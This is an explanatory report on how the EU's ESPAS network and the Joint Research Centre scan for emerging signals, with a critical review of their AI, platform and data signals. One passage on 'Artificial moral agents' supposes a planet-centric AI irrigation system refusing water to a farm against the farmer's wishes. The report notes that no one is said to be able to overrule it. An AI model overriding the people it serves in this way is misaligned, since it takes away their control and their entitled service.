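# Horizon scanning for AI and digital technology at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre

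## Who scans the horizon for the EU institutions, and what are they looking for?

Horizon scanning is a structured search for early signs of developments that are marginal today and may matter later. It is part of foresight, the practice of thinking through several possible futures before making a decision. Officials from across the EU institutions have scanned together since January 2022. They collect reports of unfamiliar developments in any policy field, discuss them in workshops, and publish short descriptions of the changes these might add up to. AI and digital platforms appear regularly, alongside food, population, defence and energy.

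The horizon scanning exercise belongs to the European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS), a foresight network of nine EU institutions and bodies. ESPAS's web page *Horizon Scanning* sets out two aims for the exercise. The first is to produce an ongoing series of reports to keep colleagues in the member institutions thinking about the longer term and beyond their own policy fields. The second is to build a community of practitioners and experts, the "future scanners", who can recognise early changes and tell others about them.

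### The bodies and how they fit together

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science and knowledge service, leads the scanning with the European Parliamentary Research Service, which does research and analysis for the Parliament. The other EU institutions in the network cooperate with them.

The EU Policy Lab does the JRC's horizon scanning. It is formally called Unit S.1 and covers foresight, design and behavioural insights, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Foresight menu*, a leaflet that explains foresight methods to policymakers. The Competence Centre on Foresight, which an outsider could easily take for a separate organisation, is now part of the Lab, as the European Commission's *About the Competence Centre on Foresight* explains. The Commission launched the Centre in June 2018 to support the use of foresight in EU policymaking. In practice,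 its name covers what the Lab offers to other departments, which is foresight methods, training and studies made to order. One of the Centre's goals is to continuously monitor emerging issues and weak signals that are "not yet on the policy radar", which is more or less horizon scanning.

ESPAS is older than the Competence Centre, and no single institution owns it. According to slides from the European Institute of Public Administration (EIPA), the Parliament took the initiative in 2009. It amended the 2010 EU budget so that the Commission would explore a shared system for identifying long-term trends, and €2 million followed for 2012 to 2014. The nine members are the Commission, the Parliament, the Council of the European Union, the European External Action Service, the Economic and Social Committee, the Committee of the Regions, the Court of Auditors, the European Investment Bank and the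 EU Institute for Security Studies. According to ESPAS, senior officials from the members sit on a steering group, and the Parliament provides the secretariat.

The leadership is joint, but the JRC seems to do more of the day-to-day work of running the scanning. New scanners write to a JRC mailbox. JRC Unit S.1 is the data controller of the scanners' online forum, the European Commission's *ESPAS Horizon Scanning* group on the Futurium platform. ESPAS scheduled its 2025 in-person workshops at the Policy Lab's premises in Brussels (ESPAS, 2025). It is harder to see from outside what the Parliament's research service contributes from month to month.

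### From a JRC bulletin to a network

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) was scanning well before 2022. Its early, undated bulletin *Scanning the Horizon* pointed EU policymakers to scientific and technological developments that might affect future policy. JRC staff compiled it from literature and specialised news. By June 2015, Scapolo was presenting foresight and horizon scanning on behalf of a JRC unit for foresight and behavioural insight (*Foresight and Horizon Scanning*, 2015).

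Until 2022, JRC staff read on behalf of policymakers. That year, officials from many institutions began sending in what they had noticed themselves. The exercise started as a nine-month pilot. The first issue of ESPAS's *Horizon Scanning* came out in July 2022 with 23 signals, and a second followed in November. The pilot then became a regular activity with the support of the EU Policy Lab.

The EU Policy Lab's *Peering into the Future* (January 2024) gives the best figures on the size of the network. By then the network had nearly 200 scanners and had collected over 1,000 signs of new, and ESPAS had published four reports containing around 100 signals in total. That is roughly ten signs for every published signal, and about five per scanner over two years, though people joined at different times and the average does not show how many were active.

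Nobody seems to have published a newer headcount. The European Commission's project page *ESPAS Horizon Scanning*, last updated in March 2026, mentions 113 signal cards for use in workshops but gives no number of scanners. The "nearly 200" figure is almost three years old, so the network may have grown or shrunk since.

ESPAS had published eleven editions of the newsletter by September 2026. The Commission says it appears three times a year with around 20 emerging issues each time, but both figures are slightly high. Going by the dates on the ESPAS list, only 2025 has had three editions so far, and the other years have had two. The tenth edition, from March 2026, had 15 signals.

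Scanners across the EU institutions can generally join the network by requesting membership of its forum. International organisations and a few other outsiders also contribute signs. In 2025 ESPAS planned four one-hour webinars on the role of scanners, the first for newcomers, and encouraged people to bring colleagues who might be interested. Commission trainees also help find and discuss signs, according to the EU Policy Lab's *Blue Book Foresight Hub* (2026). The network is broad but not representative, because its members are mostly people who work in or near the EU institutions and already have some interest in the future. The scan can only pick up what they happen to read and find strange.

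### The basic terms, on one example

Scanning terms are confusing at first because several sound alike and the organisers do not always distinguish between them. "Personal data as currency", a digital case from Issue 10 of ESPAS's *Horizon Scanning*, illustrates the differences.

A *sign of new* is one piece of factual information about a development that is different and potentially significant. Brazil's dWallet pilot would count as one, although ESPAS does not label it so in the issue. Users of dWallet deposit the private data they generate into a "data savings account". If they accept a company's offer for the data, the payment arrives in the wallet and they can move it to a bank account. A sign of new can be checked, in this case by finding out whether Brazil is running such a pilot.

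A *signal of change* is a possible development that workshop participants infer from several signs. Here they infer that personal data could become something like money, with governments helping citizens to sell it. Besides the Brazilian pilot, ESPAS cites the unions, trusts and clubs through which people pool control over their data, and it raises the idea that AI agents, as extensions of their owners, might one day have data savings accounts. A signal is a conjecture, so it cannot be checked in the way a sign can, and its strength depends on the reasons for grouping the signs together. Those reasons are debatable here, because the Brazilian wallet treats data as property that a person may sell, whereas people might join a data trust to keep their data off the market.

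*Emerging issue* means nearly the same as *signal of change*, and ESPAS uses the terms interchangeably. Any difference is one of emphasis, since "issue" draws attention to the decision that someone may have to take. For example, ESPAS notes that EU data protection law does not allow people to transfer ownership rights over their own data. A market in personal data would therefore raise a question that legislators have so far been able to leave alone. Confusingly, the JRC's *Foresight menu* lists "emerging issue analysis" as a separate tool from horizon scanning. It places horizon scanning among the tools for mapping change in the present, and emerging issue analysis among those for working out how change may unfold over time.

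In ordinary usage, a *trend* is a direction of change that one can already follow over time. If the number of electronic wallets in which governments hold personal data rose year after year, that would be a trend. ESPAS also uses this word loosely, referring to "emerging trends" when it defines signals of change. The distinction between signals and trends is still worth keeping, because by the time there is enough data to establish a trend, it is usually too late to spot it early.

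*Megatrends* are larger and slower. The Joint Research Centre's *What is strategic foresight?* describes them as forces that people can already observe and that will probably continue to shape the world for a long time. In the data example, the megatrend would be something like "accelerating technological change and hyperconnectivity". The Competence Centre used that heading to group official work on AI and 5G networks in the European Commission's *EC work relevant to accelerating technological change and hyperconnectivity*. Megatrends are already widely known. This one explains why a pilot like dWallet is possible, but it wouldn't have led anyone to expect the pilot in Brazil.

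### Two meanings of "weak signal"

The JRC uses the term *weak signal* for the products of two quite different activities, which makes it the term most likely to mislead readers of JRC publications.

In the workshops, "weak signal" and "signal of change" mean the same thing. The 2025 ESPAS programme uses "weak signals" for emerging trends and issues that are marginal now and may become important for the EU. The organisers may be dropping the word "weak". In January 2024, the EU Policy Lab wrote that participants choose the three most impactful signals from "about 20 weak signals". The Commission's project page has almost the same sentence in 2026, without "weak".

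In the JRC's text-mining reports, a weak signal is a very young technology that software has detected statistically in scientific publications and patents. The JRC began developing this approach in 2018. *Technologies at a very early stage of development that could impact the future* (Joanny, Giraldi and colleagues, 2020) defines these weak signals as very early signs of emerging technologies and works from a list of 256. *Weak signals in Science and Technologies* (Eulaerts, Grabowska and Bergamini, 2025) lists 221 in twelve clusters, one of which is AI and machine learning.

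The two kinds of weak signal differ in the subjects they can cover. "Personal data as currency" is an idea about markets, law and the state. The text-mining software could perhaps find a new technique for securing data wallets, if enough researchers had recently begun to publish on it, but it could not find the idea that governments might broker the sale of personal data. The workshops would probably miss most of the 221 technologies, because few officials would come across them in the news. The totals of 221 weak signals in one publication and about 20 in another are therefore not comparable.

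Academic usage does not settle what "weak signal" means. *Unifying weak signals definitions to improve construct understanding* (Van Veen and Ortt, 2021) starts from the many descriptions in the literature and proposes that "weak" should refer to the distance between a piece of information and what the person perceiving it already knows. By this definition, the dWallet pilot is a weak signal for an agriculture official in Brussels but no signal for a data lawyer in Brazil. The definition suits the workshops quite well, since their purpose is to show people things outside their own field, but it suits text mining badly, because a count of papers and patents is the same whoever reads it. In an older European usage, an EU-funded project on emerging science and technology issues, described in CORDIS's *Projecting problems ahead for Europe*, treated weak signals as the clues that precede an emerging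 issue, which is closer to what ESPAS calls signs of new. The safest course is to use "signal of change" for what the workshops produce and keep "weak signal" for the text-mined technologies.

### No forecasts and no probabilities

Horizon scanning is only one part of foresight. Cuhls (2019), in *Horizon Scanning in Foresight*, describes it as a search for signals that generally comes at the start of any forward-looking activity. ESPAS uses the term more broadly, so that it also covers the workshops that interpret the results, but even this longer process does not produce a forecast.

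The JRC says that foresight is no crystal ball, and its *Foresight menu* gives the purpose as a wide variety of views on the future, not prediction. ESPAS's *At the heart of EU foresight* says that, for the network, foresight is "much more about shaping the future than predicting it". Issue 3 of ESPAS's *Horizon Scanning*, from June 2023, adds that the analysis of its three main signals is not exhaustive and only indicates matters that may merit further examination. The signals are not given probabilities. Each issue leads with the three that policymakers thought could have the most impact, and these may still be quite unlikely.

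ESPAS is sometimes less careful in its texts than in its disclaimers. In Issue 3 it wrote, without any "may" or "might", that deepfakes would increasingly flood social media. Issues 1 and 3 also place their signals on a timeline with short-, medium- and long-term headings, which is a rough forecast of timing, though it gives no years.

There is a decent reason for leaving out probabilities. When a development exists as one pilot project and a handful of associations, there is no record of similar cases to base an estimate on, and a figure such as 15% would look more solid than the evidence behind it. But without probabilities, nobody can score the scanners' accuracy. A statement that something marginal may become important has no date or threshold, so it can never turn out wrong, and a reader with time for only two of 15 signals gets no help in choosing the likelier ones. Neither of the two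 declared aims requires that help. An issue that gets officials talking about the sale of personal data meets the first aim, even if nobody in Europe ever opens a data savings account.

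## How is a signal found and chosen?

ESPAS turns "signs of new" into published signals in three steps, which it calls scanning, sense-making and future impacts. People decide what goes forward at each step. For the JRC's text-mining reports, by contrast, software searches scientific publications for new terms, and people mostly remove its mistakes.

### From a forum post to the top three

Scanning begins on the Futurium forum, where scanners post signs and other members can discuss them. According to the EU Policy Lab, the scanners are mainly EU policy experts. Their workload seems light. For Issue 4, ESPAS worked from 230 items gathered over three months, when the network had nearly 200 scanners, an average of little more than one item each.

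Sense-making happens in monthly online workshops. In 2025 ESPAS scheduled two three-hour sessions a month, one on a Monday afternoon and one on a Wednesday morning, with breaks in July, August and December. Scanners from different institutions go through the month's signs, look for links between them across policy fields, and imagine what they might lead to. ESPAS describes the signs as "prompts" at this stage, so participants are free to go well beyond what the signs show, and they often do.

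The last step is a survey followed by a future impact workshop, to choose the three signals with the most potential impact. For Issue 10, ESPAS surveyed the scanning community and "a targeted set of EU policymakers". So some of the people who rank the signals also helped write them, although the issues present the top three simply as policymakers' choice. The introductions to the issues don't give the number of people who answered the survey or show how close the result was.

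Officials from all the ESPAS institutions can take part in the workshop, where they discuss the leading signals and work out possible consequences. These three-hour meetings are held in person in Brussels, which presumably favours people who work there.

The 2025 programme refers to six consecutive monthly workshops before each future impact workshop, which suggests a six-month cycle, but Issues 4 and 5 each cover three months. The two are consistent if "six" counts single sessions, held twice a month. The nine working months of 2025 would then hold exactly three cycles.

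Publishing a signal takes longer than one cycle. Issue 8, from July 2025, includes a company's plan to sell sunlight after dark using mirrors in orbit, for which ESPAS cites an Axios article from September 2024. A ten-month delay hardly matters for a subject like ageing, but it matters more for AI because a product can go from novelty to everyday use in that time.

### How many signals get through

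The selection numbers for five of the issues are as follows. The percentages are calculated from the figures that ESPAS gives.

| Issue | Items collected | Signals published | Signals as a share of items | Top three as a share of signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (November 2023) | 230 | 19 | 8.3% | 16% |
| 5 (March 2024) | 231 | 20 | 8.7% | 15% |
| 6 (November 2024) | not stated | 16 | unknown | 19% |
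| 8 (July 2025) | not stated | 15 | unknown | 20% |
| 10 (March 2026) | not stated | 15 | unknown | 20% |

ESPAS used the same procedure for Issues 4 and 5, and both had about one signal for every 12 items. The number of top-three signals was about 1.3% of the number of items. The share of items that the workshops rejected is unknown, because one signal can combine several items and ESPAS does not publish how many items are behind each signal. The share would be about 92% if each signal came from a single item. But if each of the 19 signals in Issue 4 drew on five items, for example, the workshops would have used 95 of the 230 items, or about 41%.

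From Issue 6 on, the lists are shorter, and ESPAS no longer says how many items it started from. Scanners may have sent in fewer signs, the workshops may have become stricter, or the editors may have wanted a shorter newsletter. One in five published signals now reaches the top three, so the final choice has become a little less selective.

ESPAS has also published less often than its stated three issues a year, averaging five months between issues instead of four. It published exactly every four months from November 2024 to March 2026, but the gap just before this period was eight months and the gap after it was six.

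### One signal in full: "AI-generated worlds"

"AI-generated worlds" was one of the top three signals in Issue 4. Each top-three signal gets a page with a description and references, a paragraph on how the signal could change the reader's perspective, a futures wheel, and a question that begins "What if the EU…?". The other 16 signals in the issue get a paragraph each.

The description starts with extended reality, which covers virtual and augmented reality. The expense and difficulty of building virtual worlds had limited their use. By 2023 people were using generative AI to produce images and 3D graphics for these worlds in real time, and there were ideas about turning any video into a 3D world. ESPAS noted that the experiments still needed a lot of computing power but thought they would probably become cheaper within a few years. It listed training, simulation, education and healthcare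 as possible uses.

The signal has five references. Three are a JRC report on virtual worlds, a trade magazine article about the obstacles to virtual reality in business, and a company blog post about AI-generated content. The other two, articles from PC Gamer and the virtual reality news site Mixed, cover experiments with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The evidence for the new part of the signal, that AI can generate the worlds, therefore seems to come mostly from early experiments with one image generator.

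The change of perspective that ESPAS describes is much bigger than the experiments. ESPAS argues that people took a shared world for granted when they built a global community and tried to solve global problems together. If everyone could have disposable, tailor-made worlds, people would have to rethink what holds communities together.

A futures wheel has the imagined change at the centre, its direct consequences around it, and further consequences outside those. Read from the centre outwards, the one for "AI-generated worlds" has four branches:

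| Direct consequence | Further consequence |
|---|---|
| Less need for travel and physical proximity | Rethinking public and private infrastructure needs |
| Virtual participation, but also "filter bubble" worlds and alienation | Redefining the democratic process in virtual space |
| Better learning, skills and practical knowledge | A challenge to traditional education systems |
| Virtual tourism, services and mental health care | A booming experience economy |

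The wheel is good at linking a gadget to a policy field in two steps, so an official who works on transport can see why image generators might matter to them. But it is fairly rigid. All six wheels in Issues 4 and 5 have four direct and four further consequences, so the number of branches comes from the template and doesn't indicate how far-reaching a change would be. The wheel also has no branch for the companies that would own the worlds, or for the electricity and computing power needed to run them, even though the description mentions computing power.

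The page ends with the question of what would happen if the EU enlarged to include a network of virtual worlds, which could claim to be part of the EU after meeting membership criteria. This thought experiment raises the question of what membership consists of once territory no longer matters.

The entry offers little evidence for its worry about communities. Its references support the claim that virtual scenery was becoming easier to make, but the worry also depends on many people spending a lot of time in separate worlds, and ESPAS cites nothing to show that they would want to. This matters less if the aim is to start a discussion.

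### How the text-mining series works

The JRC's series *Weak signals in Science and Technologies* comes from the team behind TIM, the JRC's software for monitoring technology. Olivier Eulaerts is the first author of every edition, with changing co-authors. The first report, by Eulaerts and colleagues in 2019, listed 256 signals. For 2020, the JRC reported 75 individual signals and four clusters. The next edition was *Weak signals in Science and Technologies in 2021*, by Eulaerts, Joanny and colleagues. The 2024 edition, with 221 signals, is the fourth, according to era.gv.at's *JRC report identifies 221 emerging technologies that could shape Europe's future* (2025). There seems to be no later edition.

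The total number of signals is a poor measure of how fast technology is advancing, because it depends partly on which topics Eulaerts and colleagues searched. For the 2024 edition, they ran several searches on particular topics, such as energy, quantum computing and medical imaging.

The JRC starts by building a dictionary of concepts. Its software extracts words, compound terms and acronyms from the titles, abstracts and keywords of about 11 million publications from 2015 to 2021 in Scopus, Elsevier's database of scientific literature. It then groups different forms of the same concept and ranks the concepts by relevance. In 2019 this produced more than four million concepts. The software searches Scopus for each concept, going back to 1996, to get one set of documents per concept.

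Next comes a score called activeness, which measures how recent the documents in a set are. In the 2024 edition:

activeness = documents from 2021–2023 ÷ documents from 1996–2023

A score of 90% means nine out of ten documents in a set come from the last three years. A topic with the same number of publications every year would score 3/28, or about 11%. Sets with high scores become "raw" weak signals.

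Many raw signals are false alarms, such as a new spelling mistake or the name of a new conference, both of which have high activeness. The team removes some of these by hand and drops sets of unsuitable size. It also measures how similar in meaning the documents in a set are. The software represents each document as a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its concepts, and takes the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The result is 0 if the documents have nothing in common and 1 if their vectors point in the same direction. A set of papers that share only a conference name gets low scores and drops out.

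The team then rebuilds the remaining sets with better search terms and adds EU-funded research projects and patents from Patstat, the European Patent Office's database. This step also helps catch old technologies with new names. Eulaerts and colleagues say they also used patents to detect signals, but in the procedure they describe, the dictionary and the first sets of documents come from Scopus alone. Patents mainly help show how close a technology is to the market. Finally, software proposes thematic clusters and the team checks each placement.

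GPT-4-32K, a language model, wrote the short description of each signal from the abstracts of the ten most cited publications on it. These descriptions need to be read with some care. For example, "Industry 5.0" is on the list of 221 technologies and the model described it as "an advanced technology in the ICT field", but Eulaerts and colleagues write in the main text that it is not a technology as such.

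### What text mining found in AI

The AI and machine learning cluster contains 25 technologies, although the text gives the number as 22 in one place and 20 in another. The main themes are privacy, security and explainability. Six of the 25 are variants of federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data. An expert might count these six as one technology, which is another reason to treat the total of 221 with caution.

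Large language models have an activeness of 99.04%, so fewer than 1% of the documents about them date from before 2021. The oldest is from 1996, which Eulaerts and colleagues take as a sign of nearly three decades of foundational work, though some of the early papers may use the same words for a different kind of model.

Large language models are an odd entry on a list of weak signals, because hundreds of millions of people had heard of ChatGPT when the report came out in early 2025. They are on the list because activeness measures recent growth in publications, not obscurity, so a widely discussed subject can score as highly as one that nobody has noticed. This is probably the method's biggest weakness as an early warning.

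To compare regions, the team divides a region's share of the publications on a technology by its share of publications in all fields. A result above 1 means the region specialises in the technology. The EU averages 1.50 across the AI cluster, but this falls to about 1.2 without one entry, multimodal hate speech detection (finding hate speech in combinations such as text and images), which scores 8.93. For large language models, the EU scores 0.68, compared with 0.92 for the United States and 0.90 for China.

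The text also contradicts the table on a point that matters for EU policy. Eulaerts and colleagues write that European and US researchers seem more concerned with ethics, citing their specialisation in human-centric and trustworthy AI. The US scores 2.25 and 2.00 on these two topics, but the EU scores 0.78 and 0.49, so by this measure it specialises in neither. The EU scores higher on explainable AI (1.72) and on trustworthy machine learning (1.67), which is a separate entry. The claim about Europe may still be true, but the two examples given don't support it.

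The patent figures are harder to trust. China University of Mining and Technology ranks first in the AI cluster with 171 patents, seven times as many as Google, and a Chinese wind power company ranks ahead of Microsoft. The same two organisations also rank highly in advanced materials and digital twins. These rankings look like the result of errors in matching applicants' names.

### What each method can miss

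The workshops depend on what officials read, and much of that is news. In Issue 8, ESPAS cites two articles, from the BBC and Time, for the top-three signal "Digital tech giants become state actors". For another top-three signal, "Military-Grade Society", it cites only an IBM web page about critical infrastructure. Nearly all the references in that issue are in English. A technically important development is unlikely to reach the forum if it has no press coverage, or has coverage only in Korean or Polish.

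The survey may also favour familiar signals, because people can more easily imagine the impact of something they have already read a lot about. Most officials in Brussels, for example, already knew by July 2025 that technology companies were powerful. But familiarity cannot be the only factor, since stranger signals such as "AI-generated worlds" are also chosen.

Text mining cannot find work that nobody has published or patented. Eulaerts and colleagues acknowledge that this is a particular problem in AI, where companies often rely on trade secrets instead of patents, algorithms are hard to patent, and the field moves too fast for the patent process. The dictionary adds a further delay because it contains only terms that researchers were using by 2021. The newest edition covers publications up to the end of 2023 at the latest, so it is too old to show the state of AI in December 2026.

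As with the sale of personal data, text mining can pick up the technology but not the social question. Of the 221 signals, the closest to "AI-generated worlds" is "metaverse", in the information and communication technologies cluster. By counting documents, Eulaerts and colleagues can show that the metaverse has a long research history and a substantial share of patents, but not that it might affect what holds a community together.

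Both methods have some safeguards. ESPAS brings together people from different institutions and policy fields, gives references for its signals, and follows the survey with a discussion. These steps widen the range of views but don't test whether a signal is well founded. The text-mining team combines automatic filters with manual checks and publishes its search terms in online dashboards, so outsiders can see how it arrived at each set of documents. In 2019 it also planned to put the signals to outside experts in a Delphi survey.

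In the first report, Eulaerts and colleagues suggested using the two approaches together as another safeguard. Text mining could flag topics for people to explore, or help confirm what a group had found. This seems like a good idea, especially for AI, where a quick literature search could show whether a signal rests on one experiment or on hundreds. ESPAS does not mention such a check when it describes the scanning process.

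## What have the scans said about AI, generative models and platforms?

"AI-generated worlds" is one of seven digital signals among the 33 that have reached the top three since July 2022 (21%). A signal counts as digital here if its main subject is software, AI, data or online platforms. This excludes "Eroding security (infra)structures", which mentions cyberattacks and Starlink only in passing. The signals in Issues 2, 9 and 11 are classified only by their titles on ESPAS's web page.

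| Issue | Digital signals in the top three |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 (July 2022 to June 2023) | none |
| 4 (November 2023) | AI-generated worlds |
| 5 (March 2024) | Artificial moral agents |
| 6 and 7 (November 2024 and March 2025) | none |
| 8 (July 2025) | Digital tech giants become state actors |
| 9 (November 2025) | none |
| 10 (March 2026) | Network literacy; Personal data as currency |
| 11 (September 2026) | Copyright Self; The Weaponisation of Visual Data |

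The count excludes "Neuroethical world" from Issue 7, a borderline case, because it is mostly about measuring brains. Including it would bring the total to eight, or 24%. ESPAS starts from a Colorado law of April 2024 that lets people access and delete data from their brainwaves, then imagines language models using such data to respond to emotional needs.

Digital subjects took four of the six places in Issues 10 and 11, but only three of the 27 in the first nine issues. The earlier issues had plenty of digital signals to choose from. Issue 3 came out about six months after ChatGPT, and at least five of its 19 signals were digital, including one on AI-made disinformation and one on chatbots as colleagues. The policymakers instead chose the expansion of the BRICS group of emerging economies, extreme inequality and new ways of producing food.

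The digital subjects have also changed. In July 2022, ESPAS's digital signals were mainly about blockchain and virtual worlds, including Web 3.0, the metaverse, crypto-mining and organisations whose rules run as computer code. Chatbots and deepfakes had appeared by Issue 3. Since 2025, seven digital signals have been in the top three. Most concern power over platforms and data, and only two are mainly about AI.

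### AI and moral judgement

In "Artificial moral agents", ESPAS considers the possibility of AI systems that take morality into account in their own decisions. Most debate about the ethics of AI instead concerns its use as a tool that may invade privacy, manipulate people or give biased results.

Designers could build such a system top-down or bottom-up. In a top-down design, they pick an approach to ethics and program the system to apply it. In a bottom-up design, the system learns moral judgement from experience. ESPAS links the bottom-up approach to virtue ethics, which puts character before rules or consequences. For example, top-down software for planning deliveries might follow a rule that no route may exceed a certain level of emissions. A bottom-up version might use thousands of routes that people had accepted or rejected to learn when a late delivery is better than a polluting one.

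Top-down designs can lock in the morality of their time. Software that applied the moral consensus of 1950 would horrify many people now. ESPAS raises this problem but mentions only advantages of the bottom-up approach, such as sensitivity to context and the ability to adapt. In the same signal, ESPAS also hopes for AI that states its values openly and lets users contest them, which is difficult to reconcile with a bottom-up approach because it can be hard to find out what such a system has learned. A more modest option in the signal is AI that helps people think through ethical questions and leaves the decision to them.

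The page ends with the question of what would happen if the EU regulated AI morality to be "planet-centric rather than human-centric". The idea is that AI agents could represent future generations, species or ecosystems. For example, an automated irrigation system under a human-centric rule would protect a river because people need it, while under a planet-centric rule it might refuse water to a farm for the river's own sake, whatever the farmer wanted. ESPAS does not say who could overrule the system. Its futures wheel includes a clash between sustainability and profit, and the risk that a few dominant companies create a false sense that their morals are universal. The risk from dominant companies seems more pressing, because it applies even if no machine ever counts as a moral agent.

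"Moral offloading to AI", from Issue 8, is about people who take advice from AI. Cognitive offloading means using an external aid, such as a shopping list, to save mental effort. Moral offloading would mean doing the same with difficult moral decisions. ESPAS bases the signal on a University of California study in which people made simulated life-or-death decisions with advice from a robot. The robot changed people's decisions in about two-thirds of cases, even though the researchers had told participants that the AI had limited capabilities and could be wrong.

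ESPAS calls this an "alarming display of excessive trust", but its summary doesn't quite support that. ESPAS gives the result first as two-thirds of people and then as two-thirds of cases. If the second is right, nearly everyone may have given way some of the time. ESPAS also doesn't mention a comparison with human advisers, so the result could partly reflect how easily people change their minds under pressure from any adviser. The longer-term effects it lists are plausible but more speculative. People might lose practice in moral reasoning, moral progress might slow, and it might become unclear who is responsible for a bad decision.

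### Love, grief and likeness

In "AI in love and religion", ESPAS described dating services in which an AI-trained avatar meets the avatars of possible partners, and apps in which people create a chatbot companion. Many users said they were in love with their chatbots. The religious examples were a church service in Germany led by ChatGPT and automated Hindu and Buddhist rituals. ESPAS added that AI might itself attract a religious following, but gave no example.

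The later signals differ on whether intimacy with technology is good for people. In Issue 8, ESPAS connected automation with a "loneliness epidemic" and warned that AI might comfort people for a while but leave them more isolated. In Issue 10, ESPAS described "digisexuality", a sexual identity for people who may feel no need for a human partner, and called for discussion without judgement. The tone probably changed because different scanners and workshops were involved, but the signals do not show a settled view within the network on chatbot companions.

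"Grief tech" covers chatbots and avatars that imitate the dead, and QR codes on graves that link to a digital profile. The imitations become more convincing as people leave more data behind. According to ESPAS, critics fear that these services could manipulate people at a vulnerable time or prolong their grief. Consent is also a problem, because many of the people imitated will have died without ever considering whether they would agree to it.

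In "Resurrecting famous politicians", ESPAS reported that a fake video of Suharto, the Indonesian dictator who died in 2008, supported a candidate in an election there. Videos of a dead party leader also supported local politicians in India. ESPAS judged that such videos were clearly recognisable as fake and did not directly spread misinformation. This is a little too reassuring, because a viewer can know that Suharto is dead and still believe that he would have backed the candidate.

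"Copyright Self" was one of the top three in September 2026. The title suggests that people might own rights in their face, voice or manner, which would give the living some protection against imitation. This is a guess, because ESPAS's web page has no description of it.

### Platforms and data

"Digital tech giants become state actors" is the broadest of the platform signals. ESPAS argues that these companies now have influence comparable to that of national governments. Its main example is Elon Musk, who has interests in satellites, social media and AI and briefly had a role in government. It also cites platforms' power to amplify or restrict political voices, with Donald Trump as the example. The comparison with states is useful up to a point, since governments may depend on a company's satellites much as they depend on an ally. But ESPAS goes too far in calling the resulting governance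 problems "unprecedented in human history", since the English East India Company had its own army and ruled large parts of India.

"Network literacy" focuses on the people who use platforms rather than on the power of platforms. ESPAS uses the term to mean the ability to understand how platforms and algorithms influence what people know, feel and believe, which goes beyond technical skill. The signal includes a complaint about "subscription slavery", in which people pay for permission to use things they once owned. It also draws on connectivism, a theory that treats learning as making connections between sources of information, both human and non-human. On this view, building good networks could matter as much for education policy as writing a syllabus.

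Both signals end with a question about separate networks. In Issue 8, ESPAS asks what would happen if the EU built a European information space with rules based on its own values. In Issue 10, it asks whether the EU could use the growing fragmentation of the internet to create networks that teach better habits. ESPAS worries that platforms shut people into personal bubbles, but neither entry addresses the objection that a European network that worked differently from the rest of the world could become a much larger bubble.

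"Personal data as currency" asks whether the EU could manage personal data as part of its social security systems. This could give citizens extra income, but the drawback ESPAS names is more state control over taxes and data flows. Synthetic data, an earlier signal from Issue 4, are a partial alternative. They are artificial records that keep the useful statistical patterns of real ones. A hospital or statistics office can share them with less risk to privacy, although they may represent unusual cases poorly. If they became good enough, companies might have less reason to buy the real data.

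ESPAS gives only a title for "The Weaponisation of Visual Data", which could refer to anything from deepfakes to facial recognition or satellite images.

### Work and science

Robots first took over repetitive manual work. In Issue 4, ESPAS suggested that humanoid robots could also affect jobs that centre on contact with people, and that such robots would soon act as guides and companions and make deliveries. New jobs might include supervising service robots in customer care.

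ESPAS cites more research in "Digital co-workers", in Issue 3. It reports preliminary findings that people find it more motivating and meaningful to work with a human than with a machine. It also cites a study in which performance and job satisfaction both improved when AI decided which tasks to delegate to people. These results are compatible, because someone may prefer human colleagues and still be glad to have software assign tasks. But they make it hard to say whether AI generally makes work better or worse.

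"Fear of obsolescence" describes the worry among employees, particularly those with a college education, that technology will make their skills irrelevant. ESPAS links this fear to stress and burnout and recommends that companies invest in continuous learning. It treats the fear mainly as a problem of wellbeing and says little about whether it is justified. If a company needs half as many people for a task, training may help some of those who lose their jobs find other work, but it won't bring the old jobs back. A harsher signal in the same issue, "Digital sweatshops", covers criminals in Southeast Asia who abduct people and force them to run internet scams, and poorly paid workers in the Philippines who process data for American AI companies.

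"Science automation" describes laboratories that run experiments with little or no human intervention. ESPAS's main example is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in the United States, where AI-guided robots make and analyse new materials. In cloud laboratories, scientists submit experiments remotely and receive the results as data. ESPAS writes that automation is still confined to well-defined procedures but expects it to enter more exploratory research and overcome human cognitive limits. The policy concern is how to keep science connected to society's values when people do less of it.

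### How early were the signals?

The dates of the sources ESPAS cites are a rough test, since they show that a practice existed by a certain time but not always that it was widespread.

| Signal | Published | Earlier evidence in the same issue | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in love and religion | November 2023 | Report of the ChatGPT church service, June 2023 | 5 months |
| Resurrecting famous politicians | November 2024 | CNN report on the Suharto video, February 2024 | 9 months |
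| Science automation | March 2026 | Berkeley Lab article on the A-Lab, April 2023 | 35 months |

"AI in love and religion" was late for at least half of its subject, since ESPAS itself described chatbots as "popular intimate companions", although a church service led by ChatGPT was still a curiosity in 2023. "Resurrecting famous politicians" was also late, because the practice had already reached elections in two of the world's largest democracies. One article that ESPAS cites describes the Indian election as "awash in deepfakes". "Science automation" has the longest gap, since news of the A-Lab was almost three years old, but it is the hardest to judge. One laboratory does not amount to wide use, and the signal may still be early for most of science.

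The omission of generative AI from Issue 1 is more serious than any of these delays, because one sentence about software that could hold a conversation would have been more useful to officials at that point than a full page a year later. ESPAS published the issue in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out, and none of its signals was about chatbots or image generators. AI appeared in signals on persuasive technology and on organisms designed by computer.

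Other signals did come early. Brazil's data wallet was still a pilot when ESPAS wrote about it. "Machine-readable world" in Issue 3 included a proposal for a fourth, white traffic light to help self-driving cars, which is still far from common on European roads. The scanners seem to get more lead time on technologies that governments must approve or build than on those people can download, though a handful of cases can't establish this.

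ESPAS presents signals as useful for the perspective they offer as well as for their novelty. In Issue 8, ESPAS calls them "new lenses for a different perspective" on what the EU faces now and in the coming years, and in Issue 10 it uses the phrase "original lenses". The European Commission similarly describes the newsletters as providing "a broader perspective on policy making". By this standard, an old fact can make a good signal. For example, officials may have known about companion chatbots but never connected them with family policy.

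This is a fair defence of individual entries, and it suits "Network literacy" well, since one of its sources dates from 2010. It doesn't work for the exercise as a whole, because the objective of horizon scanning, according to ESPAS's web page, is to detect and analyse "game changers" at an early stage. A new perspective on something familiar can be valuable, but it doesn't give anyone more time to prepare.

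### Loss of control, autonomous agents and model safety

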